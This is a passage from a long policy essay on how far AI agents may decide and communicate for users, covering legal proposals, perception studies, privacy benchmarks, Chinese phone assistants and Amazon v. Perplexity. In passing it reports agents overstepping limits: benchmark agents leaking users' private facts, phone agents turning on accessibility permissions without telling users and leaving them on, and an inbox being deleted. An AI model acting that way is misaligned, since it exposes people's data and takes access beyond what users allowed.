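In *The Interposition Problem*, Valente (2026) turns several of these concerns into a proposal for EU law. "Interposition" means an agent stands between a person and the world and interprets their intentions before anything happens. In the essay's example, a user tells an agent to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent then sends a reply that commits the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement, a decision the user did not make even though they authorised the agent.

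Valente describes three ways delegation can fail. Asking about everything causes prompt fatigue, and asking too little leaves important decisions to the agent. The third failure, "agency laundering", happens when a prompt's options, timing or design make it hard to refuse, so the record shows that the user decided, although the agent effectively did.

To decide how much freedom an agent should have, Valente looks at whether the action can be undone, how much is at stake, whether it expresses something essential about the person, and whether there is time for a proper review. Actions that are both completely irreversible and highly significant for identity form a "non-delegable core". The agent may never carry these out autonomously, even if the user consents. The essay lists five examples:

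- starting or ending an important personal or professional relationship
- making an irrevocable financial commitment above a threshold that the user sets
- making a public statement in the user's name when a lot is at stake
- taking a medical decision with irreversible physical effects
- submitting a legal filing or making a binding contract

The definition is more convincing than the list. Buying a train ticket makes a binding contract, so the last item, read literally, would stop an agent from buying one, even though the purchase reveals little about who the traveller is. The financial item lets users choose the threshold, so anyone could consent to almost any transaction by setting a limit of £10 million, although consent was supposed to make no difference.

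It is also unclear whether the core contains any decisions reserved for the person. In a comment below the essay, Valente adds the creation of further agents to the core, but would allow it with explicit human authorisation each time, which is a second confirmation. Given how people treat approval prompts, clicking to approve a medical decision or resignation that an agent has prepared would do little to make it the person's own. To keep a decision meaningfully with the person, the law would have to require them to do more than approve it.

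Valente would test products for agency laundering by measuring how quickly people approve, how varied their choices are and whether they refuse more often when the stakes are high. Very fast approval of a long contract would be a useful warning sign. Low refusal rates are harder to interpret, because users of a good agent have little to refuse. The essay has no data on how well these measures work.

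Mateescu looks at the relationship between user and agent instead of listing forbidden actions. Delegation is legitimate if it meets five conditions:

1. Authorisation: the user determines what to delegate and can change or withdraw it. Accepting general terms of service isn't enough.
2. Bounded scope: there are clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted services.
3. Intelligible oversight: the user can find out what the agent did, under which authority and why.
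4. Contestability: the user can interrupt, revise or refuse what the agent does.
5. Preservation of practical capacities: the user keeps enough involvement to go on supervising and judging.

These questions are good ones to ask about an agent that manages subscriptions or bills month after month, but they are less useful for sorting individual decisions. Mateescu counts an action as a failure of contestability if it can't be contested once the agent has carried it out, which would include sending an email or buying a £3 coffee. An agent that decides which political news someone reads could meet the first four conditions, since the user can change the settings at any time, and still strongly influence what they come to believe. Only the fifth condition might catch this, and it is the hardest to measure. One of Mateescu's suggested indicators for it is "active confirmations", but experiments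 on approval prompts give little reason to think that clicking keeps people practised in using their judgement.

### Paternalism, disability and human helpers

A ban that applies "regardless of consent" overrides competent adults for their own good. Mill wanted people to exercise their judgement but opposed forcing them to do so for their own benefit. On Scanlon's account of choice, being denied a choice that others are normally trusted with can mark a person as incompetent. A law that forbids adults to delegate could mark everyone it covers this way.

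English law handles this tension fairly well. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists the Act's principles, which include assuming that people have capacity, supporting them to decide for themselves, and accepting that someone who makes an unwise decision may still have capacity. The Act also excludes a few decisions, which nobody else can make for the person, who remains free to choose badly.

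For those few acts, a rule that nobody can waive protects people from others as well as from themselves. Michelmores describes "predatory marriages", in which someone persuades a vulnerable person to marry in order to exploit them financially. Requiring the couple to appear in person gives an official some chance to notice, which would be lost if an agent could agree to the marriage. Changing career or accepting a job offer carries no comparable risk of false consent, so a default that the user can switch off is enough.

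A requirement to act personally can also shut out disabled people if it means reading a long screen of text or pressing a particular button. The requirement should apply to the decision, not the physical act. Someone who can't use their hands may want an agent to fill in every field, and someone with a learning disability may want it to explain the options in simpler words, but both can still decide. Such help fits the principle of supporting people to decide, and an agent's help could be much easier to get and more private than a relative's.

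The same users may be easier to steer. Valente argues that people under time pressure, or with limited attention or digital skills, are most exposed to agents that decide too much, though they often benefit most from agents. An older person who relies on one explanation of two care homes has little protection if the explanation is biased towards one. A second source, such as a relative or an adviser, would help more than asking the person to confirm again.

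A decision cannot stay with a person who is no longer able to make it. It must then come from a relative, a professional or a prediction, and a model could reasonably contribute. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that predictions may inform such decisions but should not settle them alone, partly because about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences in unforeseen ways.

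The wealthy have long had assistants, brokers and lawyers make decisions for them, and people fairly ask why software should be forbidden to choose someone's shares when an investment manager may. Much of the difference lies in the duties that come with the manager's role. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, human agents owe their clients loyalty, care, confidentiality and disclosure, and can be personally liable. An AI agent follows instructions from the companies that train, host and adapt it as well as from its user, and providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

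These are reasons to regulate providers more than reasons to reserve decisions for the person. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, especially in areas like finance and health. With that duty in place, letting an agent choose investments would be much more like using a broker. The duty would make no difference to marrying or voting, which even a trustworthy solicitor can't do for a client.

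### When a shortlist already decides

Many people would prefer a middle course: the agent searches and drafts, and the person chooses. Wheeler and colleagues found that participants often favoured letting the agent do much of a task while keeping some involvement or the final say themselves. Solicitors handle wills in a similar way.

Its weakness is that an agent can decide much by choosing what to show. If it finds 200 flats and presents three, the user makes the final choice, but the agent has already rejected 197. Suppose, for illustration, that it removes any flat it expects the user to dislike and is right 74 per cent of the time, the rate in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. A flat the user would love then has a 26 per cent chance of being removed before they see it. If the agent filters once by neighbourhood and again by appearance, with independent errors at the same rate, the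 chance rises to 45 per cent.

The user can't correct this because the missing flat isn't on the screen. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that disclosing conflicts of interest helps little when the consumer never sees the options the agent passed over. Their example is Amazon's "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. Customers aren't told how it weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

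Whether a shortlist decides too much depends on why the agent left options out. If the user set a limit of £1,200 a month, the agent can drop a £1,500 flat without deciding anything for them. If it drops a flat because the area "doesn't feel right", it has made a judgement the user meant to make. When building a good shortlist, the agent would exclude options only on factual criteria the user gave, and state how many it excluded for each reason. For matters of taste, it could group the remaining flats without ranking them, and add a few at random from those it would have left out. It would also help to let the user switch to a view that ignores their profile, like the option Chinese law requires for personalised marketing.

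Instead of asking the user to describe their taste, the agent could do better by showing them a few contrasting flats at the start and asking which they prefer. Ellis and Huang's agents learned as much from two past choices as from written instructions. The comparison takes a minute or two, and the user may discover that they care about having a garden.

The same problem arises with drafts. An agent helping someone record their wishes for medical treatment could write a fluent statement about dignity and independence, and the person might sign it because it sounds reasonable. If the agent first asked what they would find unbearable and wrote the statement from their answers, it would be much more likely to reflect their own values.

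## Decisions that involve other people

A reply to the cousin's wedding invitation affects the cousin as well as the user, whereas a choice of flat mainly affects the person who will live there. The cousin never agreed to deal with an agent and can't change its settings. Suppose the cousin has asked whether the user and the user's sister are coming, and whether the user would give a short speech. The sister is in hospital and has told only a few people. The user also still owes the cousin an apology for missing the engagement party.

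An agent that answers this message could reveal the sister's illness, promise a speech without the user's knowledge, or send an apology the user hasn't read. The user can send a correction, but the cousin will still know that the sister is ill.

### Five levels of help with one reply

How much can go wrong depends on how far the agent takes the reply.

| What the agent does | Concern that first appears here |
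|---|---|
| 1. Reminds the user to answer | The agent has read a message the cousin wrote for one person |
| 2. Drafts a reply for the user to edit and send | The words may not reflect what the user thinks or feels, and they may mention the sister |
| 3. Sends the draft once the user approves it | A click can let out a mistake that the user didn't notice |
| 4. Answers family invitations under a standing rule | The cousin gets promises and apologies that the user hasn't seen |
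| 5. Conducts the whole exchange | The cousin is in a conversation with a machine, which decides what to reveal as it goes |

Even a reminder can cause problems. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interdependent privacy" for situations where one person's privacy depends on what others share. The risks it describes include storing and analysing such data as well as passing it on. A reminder probably does the cousin little harm, but the agent could do more if it remembers the message and uses it in later tasks.

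The user can see the full text at both the second and third levels. But editing a draft makes the user work through the sentences, while people often click through an approval prompt without noticing a mistake, so the sister's secret is probably safer with a draft.

The biggest change comes at level 4. If the agent sends "I'm sorry" without the user's knowledge, the user hasn't apologised. A promise sent this way still has effects, even though the user never made it. The cousin will plan around the speech, and the user will have to give it or let the cousin down.

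At level 5, the cousin may ask why the sister isn't coming, and the agent has to tell the truth, avoid the question or invent an excuse. The cousin may also reply with something private meant for a relative, and the user may never read it.

### How readers judge messages written with AI

AI can affect a reader through the wording and through the knowledge that AI was involved. Zhu and Molnar (2025) isolated the second effect in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. They gave 647 people in the US one of four emails from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you message from a close friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all four, and everyone in a given scenario read the same text. The researchers varied only what they told participants about the email's origin. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness. On the combined scale, 0 is the average.

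| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Disclosing AI use made participants judge Alex much more harshly, with a gap of 1.69 standard deviations between the first and last rows. When they were told nothing, they judged Alex as if AI had played no part, although 46 per cent of them had used a chatbot for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. However, the last row is an extreme case and is weak evidence of how people would judge a sender who reworked a draft.

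Readers may also have become more suspicious since that experiment in late 2024. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 64 per cent of participants said they had based their judgements partly on whether a post sounded like AI. Those participants rated AI-altered posts slightly lower than human-written ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that for some readers a familiar AI style now has much the same effect as a label.

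Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, examined why a label does damage. Their first experiment, with 119 people, measured how much a message reveals about its sender:

signal validity = w / (w + c)

Here w is how likely participants thought a warm person would be to write the message, and c is the same for a cold person. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell a warm sender from a cold one. An apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", so the labelled apology was no longer evidence of warmth.

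In a second experiment with 280 people, the label lowered the sender's warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7 for an apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 for a thank-you message. It made no significant difference for bragging or blaming. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label weakens the evidence a message gives about its sender, whether that evidence is good or bad. The results for blame are less conclusive, since chance could explain the differences in both experiments. But participants' explanations of why the sender used AI also fit this account. About half were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 concerned bad character.

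The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged AI users most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for computer code or daily schedules. For personal messages, they saw users as less caring and less trustworthy even when the users had finished the text themselves, had a good reason for using AI and were open about it.

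By contrast, AI wording can improve a message. In one experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, readers rated AI responses as more compassionate than those of selected human writers. The advantage was 0.65 points when readers didn't know the source and still 0.27 points when they did. But these readers were onlookers, so the result may not apply to relatives hoping to hear from a particular person.

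Wording can also seem less genuine after text passes repeatedly from one AI to another. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested personal posts after about 100 such steps. Ratings of how genuine they seemed fell from 5.25 to 3.72 for a mildly emotional post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for a strongly emotional one. A wedding reply would pass through one or two agents, so the effect would presumably be far smaller.

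These experiments mostly used invented senders, and evidence from real relationships is mixed. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analysed online posts about AI in romantic messages. Some users defended the practice ("The feelings are mine"), but negative reactions to disclosed AI use far outnumbered positive ones. But most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort. One almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her.

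The results from both samples are probably exaggerated, because people often post about relationships when something has gone wrong, and all the interviewees had used AI for such advice themselves. The cases also differ in what the AI did. The mother had asked it for advice, while one of the angriest posts was about a man who had let his partner believe he wrote love notes that were written by AI.

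### When an agent confides for its user

An agent that never mentions anything personal about its user would also be a poor correspondent, because people often become closer by telling each other about themselves. *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how an agent might share such details for its user.

In a pilot, 70 people rated how acceptable it would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, for an agent to act for them in 32 situations covering 12 tasks and 20 relationships. The median rating was about 2 for a group that included partners, parents, close friends and private matters, about 3.5 for one that included ordinary friends and colleagues, and about 4 for one that included strangers, people the user dislikes, scheduling and business negotiations.

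The researchers grouped the situations by their scores, so the groups were bound to differ. Which situations ended up together is more informative, and cousins were in the group with the lowest acceptance. The question told participants to assume that the agent could completely replicate their decisions and behaviour. If they did, fear of mistakes doesn't explain their reluctance to use it with family. They may have felt that some contact has to come from them personally.

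Zhang, Chen and colleagues then built an agent from four parts:

1. The first part assesses the conversation, the relationship and what each side wants from it.
2. The second decides whether to disclose anything and, if so, how much, in what detail and when.
3. The third guards the user's private information and releases only what the plan needs.
4. The fourth writes the reply.

Fifty participants read five conversations by the new agent and by a simpler one. In the three cases where the other side asked for unnecessary information, participants rated the new agent's replies as more appropriate, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.35. In the two where the agent was trying to build a relationship, the scores were almost equal, at 3.90 and 3.92, although the new agent's approach to disclosure matched participants' preferences more often.

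The researchers acknowledge that these judges were third parties, not the people in the conversation. This matters because the agent may disclose something partly to get the other person to open up in return. When two people do this, both take a risk. If an agent mentions the user's recent divorce to seem close, the cousin may share something private in return, while the agent risks nothing. The user may also not have wanted the divorce mentioned. This kind of disclosure seems acceptable only if the user has chosen it and the cousin knows who or what is writing.

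### What an agent reveals about someone else

Neither the user nor the recipient can consent for the sister. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied messages like this one by asking 169 people to imagine being the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about, with either a human or an AI agent sending it. Participants judged nine versions of each message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. One version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while another named Emily, where she jogged and the support group she attended.

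Using an agent made people more sensitive to names and other identifying details, but not less accepting overall. When an agent sent a message about someone else, recipients accepted versions that named the person 13 to 15 percentage points less often and the more detailed anonymous versions 14 to 16 points more often.

Leaving out names may therefore help with strangers, but it does little in a family. If the agent writes that "someone close to me is in hospital" and that the sister isn't coming, the cousin can work out the rest. An agent also can't infer the sister's wishes from what people generally accept. Guo and colleagues found that people in the same role and scenario agreed on only 59 per cent of the versions on average, where coin flips would give 50 per cent.

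Models have trouble even identifying who a message affects. Hussain and colleagues tested eight older open models on 97 scenarios. When asked whether the data belonged to several people, six models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, but the correct answer was always yes. Seven scored below 74 per cent at identifying the other people whose information was at risk.

*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated social networks. Without privacy instructions, agents that mediated between their user and another person revealed or hinted at 21 to 30 per cent of the facts they should have kept private. When agents of different users dealt with each other, the figure was 14 to 29 per cent. Instructions that taught agents to describe sensitive facts more vaguely could make them discuss those facts more. In the sister's case,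 it would be safer for the software that prepares the reply to withhold her medical news from the agent than to rely on the agent to phrase it tactfully.

There is little direct evidence on agents that date, negotiate or arrange meetings for people. The closest comes from *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which examined what people consider appropriate when a language model acts for someone in two standard economic games. People objected to letting a model divide money, but not to letting it monitor whether others had divided it fairly. According to the study, people may also react emotionally to unfair offers from machines, so users can't simply blame the agent.

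The buyer who arranged a Marketplace pickup with Muse had a more practical problem, because anyone dealing with an agent needs to know whether it can make commitments for its user.

### Why a general ban goes too far

Forbidding agents to write to people at all would be the simplest protection, but it would also block the routine messages that make up much social contact. WeChat partly does this by refusing to post for its users. If the cousin asks when the user's train arrives, "six on Friday" reveals no secret and expresses no feeling, and the cousin mainly wants the answer to be right. Participants in the delegates pilot were comfortable leaving scheduling to an agent. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people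 they were close to. Both findings come from senders, so they only suggest that recipients wouldn't mind routine messages from an agent.

A ban would also harm people who communicate better with help. *Human 2.0* describes a randomised trial in which AI gave suggestions to people responding to someone in need of emotional support. The empathy they expressed increased more than in a control group, especially among those who had struggled with it at first. Someone who finds such messages very hard to write may otherwise send nothing, which is worse for the cousin than an apology worded with AI's help.

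Readers also seem to distinguish between kinds of AI help. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023) in which AI help made an apology seem less sincere and made readers less willing to forgive. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct the text. A ban on AI-written apologies would be much too broad if it also covered grammar checks.

### Disclosure, consent or a draft

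In the EU, disclosure is now partly a legal duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that, since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The duty applies when the AI communicates with someone itself, not through a human intermediary. At level 5, the provider would therefore have to make sure the cousin knew from the first message. If the user edits and sends a draft, the cousin doesn't have to be told.

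It is harder to tell whether the duty covers a single reply sent under a standing rule, because it applies to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, not ones that only send automated responses. According to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a label on an email sent by an AI system is an example of suitable notice, but "I am a digital assistant" is too vague and a notice in the terms of use is inadequate. The duty doesn't apply if the cousin's own agent handles the exchange, because it doesn't cover communication between machines.

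It makes sense to put this duty on providers, because users have little reason to disclose voluntarily. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers' impression of the sender was −0.94 when the sender admitted using AI and 0.43 when the sender said nothing. Even if half of all silent senders were later found out, silence would still leave a better impression on average unless readers rated those senders below about −2.3. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people preferred open use of AI to secret use when they compared the two directly, but a reader who never learns of the secret use can't make that comparison.

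Disclosure gives the cousin a fair chance to decide what to say to the agent. It doesn't help the sister, make an automatic apology real, or tell the cousin whether a "yes" from the agent counts. *The Interposition Problem* argues that users need to know what their agent can do without approval, as well as that it is an AI. Recipients need the same information, so a useful notice would read something like "I can confirm travel times, but only Sam can agree to a speech."

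Asking for consent goes further than giving notice, and it is most useful when it covers a whole exchange. The user or the agent could ask the cousin once whether the agent may handle the arrangements, and the cousin should be able to switch to the user at any point. Asking before every message would only shift prompt fatigue to the cousin. The sister's consent is a separate matter. The agent could suggest that the user ask her what the family may know, and it should leave her news out until she answers.

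A draft-only limit suits apologies, promises and news about other people, because the user can change the text before anyone else reads it. It won't remove the disapproval that the University of Kent studies found, since participants disapproved even when the user had finished the message. But someone who starts from a draft, rewrites it and means every word has still apologised, even if the recipient would have preferred a less polished letter.

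The same limit would work for ending a relationship, which, according to *The Interposition Problem*, cannot be delegated even with consent. The user would have to make the decision and send the message themselves, but could still get help with a difficult sentence. Forbidding that help too would do little more for the recipient.

These limits work best when they apply to parts of a message instead of the whole. In the reply to the cousin, the agent could send the arrival time on its own, clearly labelled, ask the user about the speech, and say nothing about why the sister isn't coming. For the missed party, it could remind the user that an apology is due and offer help once the user has written a first line.

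## How phone assistants draw the lines

Companies that sell phone assistants have had to decide which parts of an errand to automate, which to ask the user about and which to leave to the user. An early example is the Nubia M153, which the phone maker ZTE launched on 1 December 2025 with an assistant built on Doubao, an AI model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A user could ask for the cheapest pair of a particular shoe, and the assistant would open several shopping apps, compare prices, collect coupons and fill the basket, as Huxiu's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026) describes. The assistant left only the payment to the user.

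ByteDance's assistant operated apps by reading the screen and simulating taps, and the apps' owners had no say in this. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) explains that the assistant held a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers usually keep for their own system components.

Within days, WeChat was logging users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment, and two large banks were telling customers in their apps to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat denied deliberate action and suggested that its existing security controls had caused the logouts. According to Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, Taobao and Alipay also blocked the phone, and banks could not tell the agent's actions from their customers'.

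ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent, and that it did not make payments or verify identity for the user. On 5 December it still announced limits on using the assistant in financial apps, in some games and for collecting rewards (TMTPost, *AI Assistant "Doubao" to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations*, 2025). Reserving payments for the user did not cover everything an assistant can do in a banking app. In a video that Sacks describes, one user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged into Doubao, although no money had moved.

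### Three Chinese designs and Gemini

By September 2026, three Chinese companies had assistants with quite different rules, which Zhang Ying (2026), in *阿宝、小微和豆包*, compares for the Internet Law Review.

Alipay, a payment app that also hosts other companies' services as "mini-programs", launched an assistant called Abao in June. A user turns it on by switching the whole app to an AI version. Abao can then use every mini-program and read bills, orders and utility payment records, unless the user turns off each kind of access in the settings. Payments, other movements of money and medical insurance need separate confirmation. Some merchants have built an interface that specifies what Abao may call and which steps need confirming. For other merchants, Abao reads the screen and taps through the mini-program, and those who don't want this have to take action themselves.

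WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, also arrived in June, but almost all of its access is off by default. The developer of a mini-program first decides whether to join and what to make available, and the user then has to authorise access. Data sharing between different services is off by default. Xiaowei can recommend products and prepare an order, but the user has to make the payment, enter the password and complete any fingerprint or face check. It can help write a post, but in several tests it declined to publish one to the user's feed or to send mass messages.

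WeChat also gives Xiaowei a separate payment card, with a limit and permitted uses that the user sets. Even if the user has to complete every payment, the limit helps when they approve one without reading it, which experiments suggest is common.

ByteDance tried again with the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which went on sale on 16 September 2026. ifeng Tech's *新一代豆包手机助手开售，AI时代的robots协议也来了* (2026) reports that the user must confirm payments, publishing and other high-risk actions each time. A button with a fingerprint reader wakes the assistant without a separate unlocking step. The fingerprint establishes who started the task, but it can't replace confirmation of a payment the assistant proposes later.

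Some apps offer the new assistant a direct interface. For the others, it still operates the screen, under rules that ByteDance calls the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). App developers can use SAEP to set seven kinds of restriction:

- a ban on operating the app at all
- a ban on operating particular pages
- a ban on screenshots or simulated input
- a ban on changing content
- a limit on publishing content
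- a limit on deleting
- a limit on claiming rewards, such as coupons

These distinctions are finer than those most permission systems make. A mail company could let the assistant search a mailbox but not delete anything in it, which would have protected Summer Yue's inbox. But the developer sets these restrictions, not the user.

The protocol began on 14 September with a 30-day notice period, during which the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. Afterwards, ByteDance would gradually give the assistant access to apps whose developers had not replied, depending on how risky it considered them. The assistant would still have no access to apps whose developers had refused. In National Business Daily's launch-day test (*"豆包手机二代"落地*, 2026), the assistant could not post, order food or shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao.

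By the end of the notice period, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). About three quarters of the refusals came from four groups of companies: Tencent and its affiliates (65), Alibaba's group (23), Kuaishou (14) and Meituan (11). Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance says it will respond within three working days.

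ifeng Tech compares SAEP to robots.txt, the file that has told search engines since 1994 which parts of a website to leave alone. Both depend on the visitor's cooperation, and both treat silence as permission. But a crawler that misreads the file copies a page, whereas an assistant can place an order or delete a file. Huxiu's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) objects that ByteDance still holds the same system permission and has only promised not to use it on apps that refuse. The article goes too far in calling the permission something no app can resist, since several apps resisted it in December. Still, an app's refusal takes effect through ByteDance's software, so its owner has to trust ByteDance to honour it.

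Google's Gemini can also operate apps through the screen, and it leaves the final confirmation to the user. Google's other method, AppFunctions, lets developers open particular functions of their apps to an AI system. Like the interfaces that Alipay and ByteDance prefer, it lets the developer decide in advance what the assistant can access.

### The wedding errand on four assistants

The table applies these rules to the trip to the cousin's wedding. "Alone" means the assistant can take the step without asking again, and "unclear" means public descriptions don't show whether it can.

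| Step | Alipay's Abao | WeChat's Xiaowei | Second Doubao phone | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the wedding date | Unclear | Unclear | Alone in texts and notes stored on the phone; refused in WeChat | Unclear |
| Search for flights and rooms | Alone in mini-programs | Alone, once the developer and the user have agreed | Alone in apps open to it; refused in Meituan and others | Unclear |
| Fill in the booking | Alone in mini-programs | Alone, on the same conditions | Alone in apps open to it | Unclear |
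| Pay | Asks | Leaves it to the user | Asks | Asks |
| Clear the old travel emails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the mail app's owner can forbid deletion | Unclear |
| Draft the reply | Unclear | Alone | Unclear | Unclear |
| Send the reply | Unclear | Unclear for a single message; refuses mass messages | Refused in WeChat; unclear elsewhere | Unclear |

The companies agree most about payment. None of the four lets its assistant pay without involving the user, even for a £3 coffee. WeChat's design comes closest to leaving payment to the user, but when the user enters a password for an order that Xiaowei has prepared, that is still a form of confirmation.

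Deletion gets much less attention. An assistant that asks before a small payment might still empty a mailbox without asking, and a buyer would have to test the assistant to find out.

Whether an assistant can send the reply depends heavily on the company that owns the messaging app. A Chinese cousin would probably send the invitation through WeChat, which the Doubao assistant isn't allowed to operate. The assistant therefore can't reveal the sister's illness in an automatic apology there, but it also can't send the train's arrival time, because WeChat refused every action in the app. Xiaowei is more selective in refusing to post to the feed, though sources don't say whether it would send a private message containing an apology.

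Didi, the ride-hailing company, and the map apps of Alibaba and Baidu also refuse to let the assistant operate their apps through the screen, according to JRJ's *150余款应用拒绝向豆包手机助手开放屏幕自动化操作权限* (2026). The assistant can use Caocao, a smaller ride-hailing service that has agreed to take part, so the traveller may not get a car from the company they would have chosen.

### Must the app's owner agree as well?

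Chinese lawyers use the term "dual authorisation" for this dispute over whether an agent needs consent from an app's owner as well as its user. The Wuhan University law scholar who proposed limiting authorisation by task traces the idea to unfair competition cases in which courts held that a company collecting data from another company's platform needed the platform's permission as well as the user's. If the rule were applied to agents, either the app's owner or the user could block a task.

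The scholar thinks this leads to an absurd result, in which a traveller may lawfully press the search button in their own account but an agent may not do so on the traveller's instructions. The agent's developer would need permission from thousands of apps, including competitors. Users would suffer, including older people trying to register at a hospital and disabled people who struggle with complicated screens. China Entrepreneur's *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026) quotes Ge Jiangqiu, a law scholar at Fudan University, who also rejects dual authorisation because he thinks the user should bear the legal effects of what an agent does.

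The scholar adds that China's revised unfair competition law doesn't require advance permission. It forbids companies from obtaining one another's data by improper means, such as fraud or getting around technical protections. This helps the users' side less than it seems, because an app's owner can argue that an assistant with system-level control gets around its protections. An industry committee's guidelines of 1 December 2025 similarly bar agents from bypassing an app's verification by imitating the user.

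App owners base their case mainly on security. Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, told staff that sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible. ByteDance had said that it did not store screen content in the cloud or train models on it. Both statements could be true, since a company can process a screen on its servers without storing it, but users have to trust the company not to store it.

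The concern extends beyond ByteDance. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, which found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions without telling users. These permissions, meant for tools such as screen readers, let software read passwords and chats. Some of the phones turned them off after the task, but others left them on after using them to hail a car.

The security case is strongest in finance, where one wrong action can empty an account. Several banks and technology companies have written a standard that applies dual authorisation to this sector, forbidding agents to read or operate a financial app's screens without the institution's consent. As Huxiu's critic points out, ByteDance's cloud business helped write the standard, although ByteDance's phone assumes that other apps' developers consent unless they object.

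An agent that goes straight to the cheapest shoe skips the advertisements and recommendations that fund the shopping app. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, expects that apps and agents will need compromises such as paid interfaces and revenue sharing to coexist (SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*). ByteDance would gain what the apps lose, because the company that receives a user's request can influence which service handles it. At launch, the assistant could operate only a few services, including ByteDance's own.

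The platforms' conduct also suggests that security is not their only reason for blocking assistants. Alipay refuses to let ByteDance's assistant operate its screens, but Abao operates the mini-programs of merchants who never agreed to it. Alipay can reply that these mini-programs run inside its own app, where it can supervise Abao. WeChat is working with five phone makers to link their assistants to its own, but Huxiu reports that WeChat left ByteDance out. At the Fudan seminar that Ning covered, two lawyers said that commercial interests were the real reason for most blocking.

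A general veto for app owners seems too broad, and so does a rule that the user's consent is always enough. A mail company can fairly stop mass sending, and a bank can fairly insist on knowing when an agent is acting, but neither reason justifies a ban on looking up a train. The Wuhan scholar would let platforms detect unusual logins and stop malicious requests, but not exclude a visitor merely for behaving like a machine. A useful test, which a speaker at the seminar drew from EU law, is whether the platform allows its own assistant to do the same thing. SAEP's separate restrictions would allow narrow refusals. However, ByteDance's list doesn't give the reasons for any refusal, so users can't tell whether an app is protecting them or its own advertising.

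European regulators have been less willing to leave the choice to platforms. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, after finding that a new fee had the same effect as a ban. ifeng Tech reports that in July the Commission required Google to open system-level Android permissions to competing assistants.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American court case raised the same question under a law against computer intrusion. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

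On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access, whether or not its customers had. In effect, this required dual authorisation, from both the customer and Amazon.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the court's finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the help of a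 tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or its Californian counterpart.

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents (WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026)). The Wuhan scholar cites the decision in support of user control, but it supports only part of that argument. The court was interpreting a criminal statute, and courts read such statutes narrowly, as a speaker at the Fudan seminar noted. It did not require Amazon to let the assistant in, and a company that can't sue for intrusion can still try to block an agent technically, as WeChat did.

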